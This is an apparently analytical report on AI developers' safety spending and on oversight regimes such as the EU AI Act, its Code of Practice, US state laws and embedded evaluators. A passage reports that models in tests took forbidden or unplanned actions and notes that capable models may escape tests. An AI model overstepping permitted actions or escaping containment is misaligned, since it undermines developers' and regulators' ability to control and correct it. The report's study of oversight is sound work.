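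By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing in his essay that spending on risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. Anthropic published its compute figures the following week.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described the steps Anthropic had already taken. According to Mathur, the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic also postponed training its next frontier model from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then.

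Adding 100 people would increase the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic by 84%. If Anthropic is right that the estimate was far too low and the true number was 400, the increase would be 25%.

It is unclear how much the reassigned employees' work will change. Anthropic is improving its training data and reinforcement learning environments to make models better aligned. An engineer who used to choose training data for coding skills may now choose it to prevent deception, which would be a real change of purpose. If the engineer still does both, the change will be smaller than it appears on the organisation chart. Salaries may stay the same in either case, so the move can raise the share of staff who work on safety without raising the company's total spending.

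The delays may have cost more than the reassignments, but none of the published safety figures would include them. If a new model would have brought in an extra $200 million a week, a six-week delay would cost $1.2 billion in revenue. Pausing other training also raises safety's share of research compute, even if safety teams get no additional chips.

### Incidents compared with certificates

OpenAI's changes in August seem more closely connected to the summer's events than to certification. The company introduced monitoring within weeks of a break-in that better monitoring might have caught. Anthropic's largest known reassignment came 22 months after it announced its certificate, though it may have hired safety staff earlier without saying so.

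A tracking site first recorded OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certification on 10 June 2026, about ten weeks before OpenAI announced the monitoring system. Someone comparing OpenAI's spending before and after June might therefore attribute an increase to the certification when OpenAI made it because of the break-in and the Astra results.

The evidence for an effect of incidents is weaker at Anthropic. According to Amodei, Mathur reports, neither a safety or security incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the delay. But Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* presents the staff moves as a response to a new threat, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all reported since July that models in tests had taken actions their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Amodei may have meant only incidents at his own company,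 and a chief executive has reason to present such a decision as voluntary.

More capable models could explain both the incidents and the spending. A model that is better at hacking is more likely to escape from a test, and it gives its developer more reason to spend on protection. In his September essay, Amodei gave the speed of progress since the summer as the first of two reasons for slowing down. Astra's test results contributed to OpenAI's decision even though Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

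The Astra case gives some support to the idea behind management systems. OpenAI had written down in advance what would count as a critical risk, and a test result near that threshold helped change what the company did. A procedure can therefore matter if it contains a threshold the company takes seriously. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose its own thresholds, and OpenAI could have kept this one without a certificate.

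Companies were also under pressure from their employees. Transformer reports that more than a thousand people at frontier AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement warning that capabilities could outpace people's ability to understand or control them. In his November essay, Amodei describes pressure from job candidates. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

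Anthropic's stock market listing is another possible influence. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the November announcement came two weeks after the listing. The listing may have given the company money for a delay it could not have afforded before, or a reason to reassure new investors.

A rise in reported incidents may be partly a result of safety spending as well as a cause of it, because a developer that spends more on monitoring will discover more incidents, including old ones. The break-ins that went unnoticed for months would have caused no reaction until someone found them.

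Certification might still affect how a company responds. The shared clauses of management-system standards require a firm to correct failures and remove their causes, so a certified developer may have had people and procedures ready when its models misbehaved. Meta would be a useful comparison because it also reported incidents but is not among the certificate holders that CEPA's Anda Bologa lists. A researcher would need to know which parts of the business the two certificates covered, and how much compute and staff time Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave to safety before and after July, counted the same way.

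## Legal duties and outside checks on AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta can refuse to show a researcher their safety budgets. Refusing the European Commission is riskier, because since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models that withhold information it has formally requested.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for these models and for AI systems with sensitive uses, which it calls high-risk:

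| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A program that ranks job applicants | The model behind a widely used chatbot |
| Duties apply from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |
| Management system | Required by Article 17 | A safety framework, under a voluntary code |
| Resources | "Resource management", with no amount | Appropriate staff, money, information and compute, with no amounts |
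| Who checks | Often the company itself, then national authorities | The European Commission |
| Maximum fine for most breaches | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |

### Article 17 and the European standard

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it under its own name, to run a quality-management system. If a start-up sells a hiring tool built on Claude, this duty falls on the start-up, not on Anthropic. Frontier developers therefore come under Article 17 mainly when they sell high-risk systems themselves.

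The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists 13 things that the quality management system must include. Several also appear in ISO/IEC 42001, such as written procedures, data management and clear responsibilities. Others are more specific to the law, including a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for reporting serious incidents, and tests before, during and after development.

Of the 13 elements that the EU AI Act requires in a quality management system, only one concerns resources. It covers "resource management, including security-of-supply related measures". A company could satisfy the supply part by arranging a second cloud provider, without hiring any testers. Smaller companies may run a simpler system, but they still have to achieve the level of protection that the Act requires.

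For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, the provider checks its own system before selling it. Some biometric systems and products such as medical devices need an outside assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. The manufacturer normally chooses and pays that body, much as it would an ISO certifier. National authorities can investigate any system once it is on the market.

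None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), to simplify how the Act takes effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. A company that had planned to hire testers for the first deadline could delay hiring them by 16 months. The delay also gives researchers time to record a baseline of what companies spend before Article 17 applies, which nobody appears to have done for ISO/IEC 42001.

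The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted a European standard for the Article 17 system, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July after circulating it in draft as prEN 18286, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the two bodies claim that the standard "changes everything".

The standard changes the legal position of companies that use it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so providers that apply it are presumed to comply with Article 17. The presumption took effect on 14 October. An authority that thinks such a provider's system is inadequate now has to prove it.

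A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gets no such presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the ISO standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the system the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard. Under the ISO standard, a maker of hiring software might aim to reduce complaints from employers, and an auditor could find that its management system does this well. The Act also protects job applicants, who are not the company's customers and may never learn that software rejected them.

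Certification is still useful preparation for Article 17, because the company can reuse its internal audits, training records and risk assessments. Article 17 should therefore affect spending less at certified companies than at others, so a study of either certification or Article 17 should record whether each company is certified and whether Article 17 applies to it.

EN 18286 covers only the management system. The Commission has also asked for standards on risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EN 18286 was the first of these standards to gain legal status, so companies that prepare early have detailed guidance on organising their work before they have equivalent guidance on how well a system must perform. They may therefore spend more on consultants and procedures than on tests at first, even if they intend to pay for both.

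### What the Code of Practice says about resources

Under the Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it is among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The drafters of the safety chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They also doubted that the computing threshold would remain suitable for long.

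The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In July 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

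The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has a more demanding rule on resources than ISO/IEC 42001. Under Measure 8.2, a developer's management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for systemic risk. These resources must be appropriate for the risks its models pose. Clause 7.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires only the resources that the management system needs.

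Suppose a developer's new model is much better at hacking than the last one, but its testing team stays the same size. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer could argue that the team still meets the testing objectives it has set. Under the Code, the Commission could object that the developer didn't expand the team to match the increased risk.

The Code defines "non-state external threats" as attacks by groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It doesn't specify a team size or budget for the defender.

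Measure 8.1, on responsibilities, is much easier to check than Measure 8.2, because the Code describes arrangements that would satisfy it and gives no comparable description for Measure 8.2. Under these arrangements, a board committee oversees systemic risk, and research or product executives are responsible for managing the risks they create. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors this work and does not also run research or product development. Someone also assures the board that the arrangements are adequate, with help from internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones. If a developer does all this in a way that suits its risks, the Code presumes that it has met the measure.

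EU guidance has the same imbalance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets all three measures on responsibility, resources and risk culture. It concentrates on responsibilities because these most need clarification, and gives a detailed checklist only for that measure. But a company can quickly appoint a chief risk officer with a staff of three. It is harder to decide whether three people are enough, and that decision affects the budget more.

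A developer also has to give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining its safety work when it puts a model on the market. In the report, the developer must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test. It must also describe the access and other resources it gave to its own evaluation teams and to outside evaluators.

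This last requirement could produce the figures missing from public accounts. If several developers reported the compute and staff time behind their tests of models' hacking skills, the AI Office could see whether one of them used a tenth as much as the others on a similar model. It would receive new figures as developers updated their reports, in most cases at least every six months for their most capable models. But the Code requires a description rather than a number, so the AI Office may have to request the amounts.

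The public would see much less than the AI Office, which receives the full report with redactions only where national security law requires them. Developers publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary covers the results and safeguards at a high level and leaves out sensitive commercial information, so a developer could omit its evaluation budget.

Another commitment requires developers to have enough resources to track, document and report serious incidents, in proportion to the severity of the incident and the extent of the model's involvement. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a developer must first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. A developer that takes months to notice such a break-in would not violate that deadline, since the five days start only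 when it finds out, but it would have trouble arguing that its monitoring was adequate.

### How the Commission can check

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order companies to withdraw them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also impose fines. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

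In late August 2026 the Commission sent its first known requests. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, Arab48 reports. Some were Chinese, but the Commission did not name any. More than 30 is at least twice the number of companies the Code's drafters expected to have systemic-risk duties. Either the rules now cover more developers than they expected, or the Commission also wrote to companies that have only the basic duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. A request does not mean a company has broken the rules.

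The hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue and $300 million of compute for safety research could be fined at most 3% of revenue, or $600 million, twice the value of its safety compute. But if it put its chance of receiving that fine at 5%, the expected cost would be $30 million, and on that calculation alone it would spend no more than that to avoid the fine.

Losing access to the EU market could cost more. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, it would lose about $77 million for each week its models were unavailable there, or $600 million in about eight weeks. A developer that takes this possibility seriously has a strong reason to spend on whatever the Commission is likely to examine.

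The Commission's checks are also closer to the reformed system in Gujarat than to ISO certification, because the developer does not choose or pay the evaluator. An expert who reports that a model is dangerous therefore does not risk losing the developer as a client. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it has a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise it.

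The outside evaluators who test a model before its release have a weaker position. Under the Code, the developer chooses the evaluator and has to explain its choice or, if it uses none, show that it qualifies for an exemption. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the developer, but a small firm that earns most of its income from two or three AI companies may find it hard to be independent in practice. Italy's accreditation body sees the same danger in ISO certifiers with one dominant client.

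The Code requires developers to give the AI Office any available reports from evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements, and to let the evaluators keep control over publication. A strict enough confidentiality agreement, however, may prevent an evaluator from publishing its report.

### State laws and the White House accord

American states rely more on publication and less on large fines. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

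A framework is a kind of management system, since the developer has to write down how it assesses risks and who makes decisions. Neither law sets a minimum safety budget. For the hypothetical developer, a fine of $1 million would be about 0.3% of what it spends on safety compute. The fine may matter less than the published framework, which lets employees, customers and the state compare what a company promised with what it did, though this also gives the company a reason to promise little.

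Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. As with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies will have to undergo the audit even if they see no benefit in it, and most of the cost will probably be internal.

The effect of the Illinois audits will depend on what the auditors examine. If they only check whether a developer follows its own framework, a developer that promises little will pass easily. Auditors who could also rerun some of the developer's tests, or judge whether they were the right ones, would give such a developer a reason to do more. But that work would require hiring people who could earn far more at the company they were auditing.

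Two California bills address who should check AI developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. This protection could be worth far more than an ISO certificate, so more companies would seek certification. They would also have more reason to look for a lenient certifier, and certifiers competing for their business would have reason to be lenient. The scheme would depend on the attorney general withdrawing approval from lenient certifiers.

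AB 1405, introduced in the same session, would have AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. It would not require developers to hire an auditor, so on its own it gives them no reason to spend more on safety. A public register could still help buyers tell experienced auditors from new consultancies, and complaints would gradually show which auditors had poor records.

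The federal arrangement is a voluntary accord that is not legally enforceable. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, topics that largely overlap with those of a management-system standard. Its signatories include Meta, which had rejected the EU's Code. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps the loss of the government's goodwill.

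Responsible Care, which also had weak sanctions, seems to have brought improvements that needed managers' attention but not ones that needed money. The accord could likewise lead boards to discuss safety more often without changing research budgets.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Anthropic's chief executive also committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. An evaluator working inside a developer could see things that an ISO auditor on a yearly visit would probably miss, such as a test that the company shortened because a release was near. The evaluator could also check the company's reported safety share against the compute logs that Dean and Larsen propose.

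These are still pledges by the companies that the evaluators would watch. A developer that volunteers for inspection can normally choose the inspector, decide which systems the inspector sees, and end the arrangement. An embedded evaluator would be independent in the way Gujarat's reformed auditors were only if someone other than the developer chose and paid the evaluator, and a second team rechecked some of the findings. The developer would also have to accept publication of results it disliked, except for details that could help someone misuse a model or attack the company.

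Even so, evaluators with good access but a contract that does little to protect their independence might be more useful than independent evaluators who see only documents. Even an honest outsider may miss what a model can do if they cannot run it without its safeguards.

Embedding evaluators could cost very little. If a developer paid for ten of them at $500,000 a year each, it would spend $5 million a year. As with a certificate, any larger effect on spending would come from the repeated tests or delayed releases that followed.

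### Promises that companies can change

Developers began writing safety frameworks before any law required them. A framework describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, which results would cause concern, and how it will respond. OpenAI's response to Astra suggests that these thresholds for concern can affect decisions, although a company can change the thresholds it sets voluntarily.

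In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and the others don't, less careful developers may end up with the most capable models. The change also shows how little a voluntary commitment guarantees, since Anthropic dropped the pledge when keeping it might have become expensive.

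Nine months later, Anthropic postponed the training of its next frontier model anyway. An analyst who judged the company by its policy would have expected less caution in 2026 than in 2025, but the postponement suggests more. The new policy may have had little influence on that decision, though it does make it harder for outsiders to hold the company to its next decision.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, found in July 2026 that developers were retreating from their earlier pledges. Its index is unusual among these checks because the companies do not choose the institute or pay for the grades, and the institute publishes the results. Its weakness is that graders rely mainly on public documents and what companies choose to tell them, so they can detect a deleted pledge more easily than a smaller evaluation team. The institute also has an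 interest in showing that voluntary commitments fail, though in Anthropic's case anyone can compare the old policy with the new one.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not have prevented Anthropic's change. An auditor might check whether the right people approved the new policy and whether the company had updated its risk assessment. If both had happened, the auditor could treat the revision as evidence that the management system was working.

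### Substance or documents

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have the best chance of increasing substantive safety spending. They tie resources to the danger of the model rather than to objectives that the company sets, and the Commission can inspect the model as well as the paperwork. The costs of failing to comply are also large enough to matter to a company's finances. In Gujarat, factories cut their pollution when a regulator that could shut them down received accurate readings. A similar combination of reliable information and enforcement power might persuade a developer to give its evaluators more compute before the Commission questioned whether they had enough.

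The rules may also help people inside the companies who argue for more safety spending. A head of safety who asks for 20 more engineers today has to persuade colleagues that those engineers would be more useful on safety than on the next product. Under the Code, the same person could add that management has to oversee whether the safety team's resources are appropriate, and that the AI Office may read about it in six months. Del Río and colleagues found that Spanish firms spent more on environmental research after changing how they divided responsibilities, which gives this idea some indirect support.

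Much of the extra money may well go to documents. An official can check within an hour whether a company has appointed a risk officer, filed a report and kept a record for ten years. Deciding whether 5,000 chip-hours are enough to test a model for biological risks takes much longer and requires expertise. A company with limited time will tend to complete the paperwork before it considers whether its testing is adequate. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act led to a great deal of paperwork, even though it dealt with accounts, which are easier to check than the dangers of a new model.

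The documents are unlikely to cost a frontier developer much money, but they could take up a lot of its experts' time. If Model Reports, incident records and audits required the equivalent of ten full-time people at $500,000 each, they would cost around $5 million a year and occupy 8% of a safety staff of 119, the number Glass.ai found at Anthropic. Some of that time is well spent, because a team that has to justify its conclusions may discover that a test was too easy. But once the team is repeating the same explanation in report after report, it would do more good by running another test.

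Smaller companies face a different balance between administration and testing. A start-up with 15 employees that sells hiring software may need a consultant, a compliance manager and new record-keeping software before December 2027, and these could easily cost more than its present testing. It may also start testing for discrimination for the first time. Its spending on both administration and testing would then rise, and a study of only the total would probably overstate how much testing the law had caused.

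In the United States, the strongest reasons to expect legal duties to produce mostly documents are that fines are small and developers can write their own frameworks. For Article 17, the strongest reasons are that companies often assess themselves and that the first official standard covers how to run the management system. These reasons apply less to the Commission's supervision of frontier models, provided that it uses its powers. A useful early sign would be a decision that a developer's evaluators had too little compute or too few staff, because every other developer could then compare its own team with a real case.
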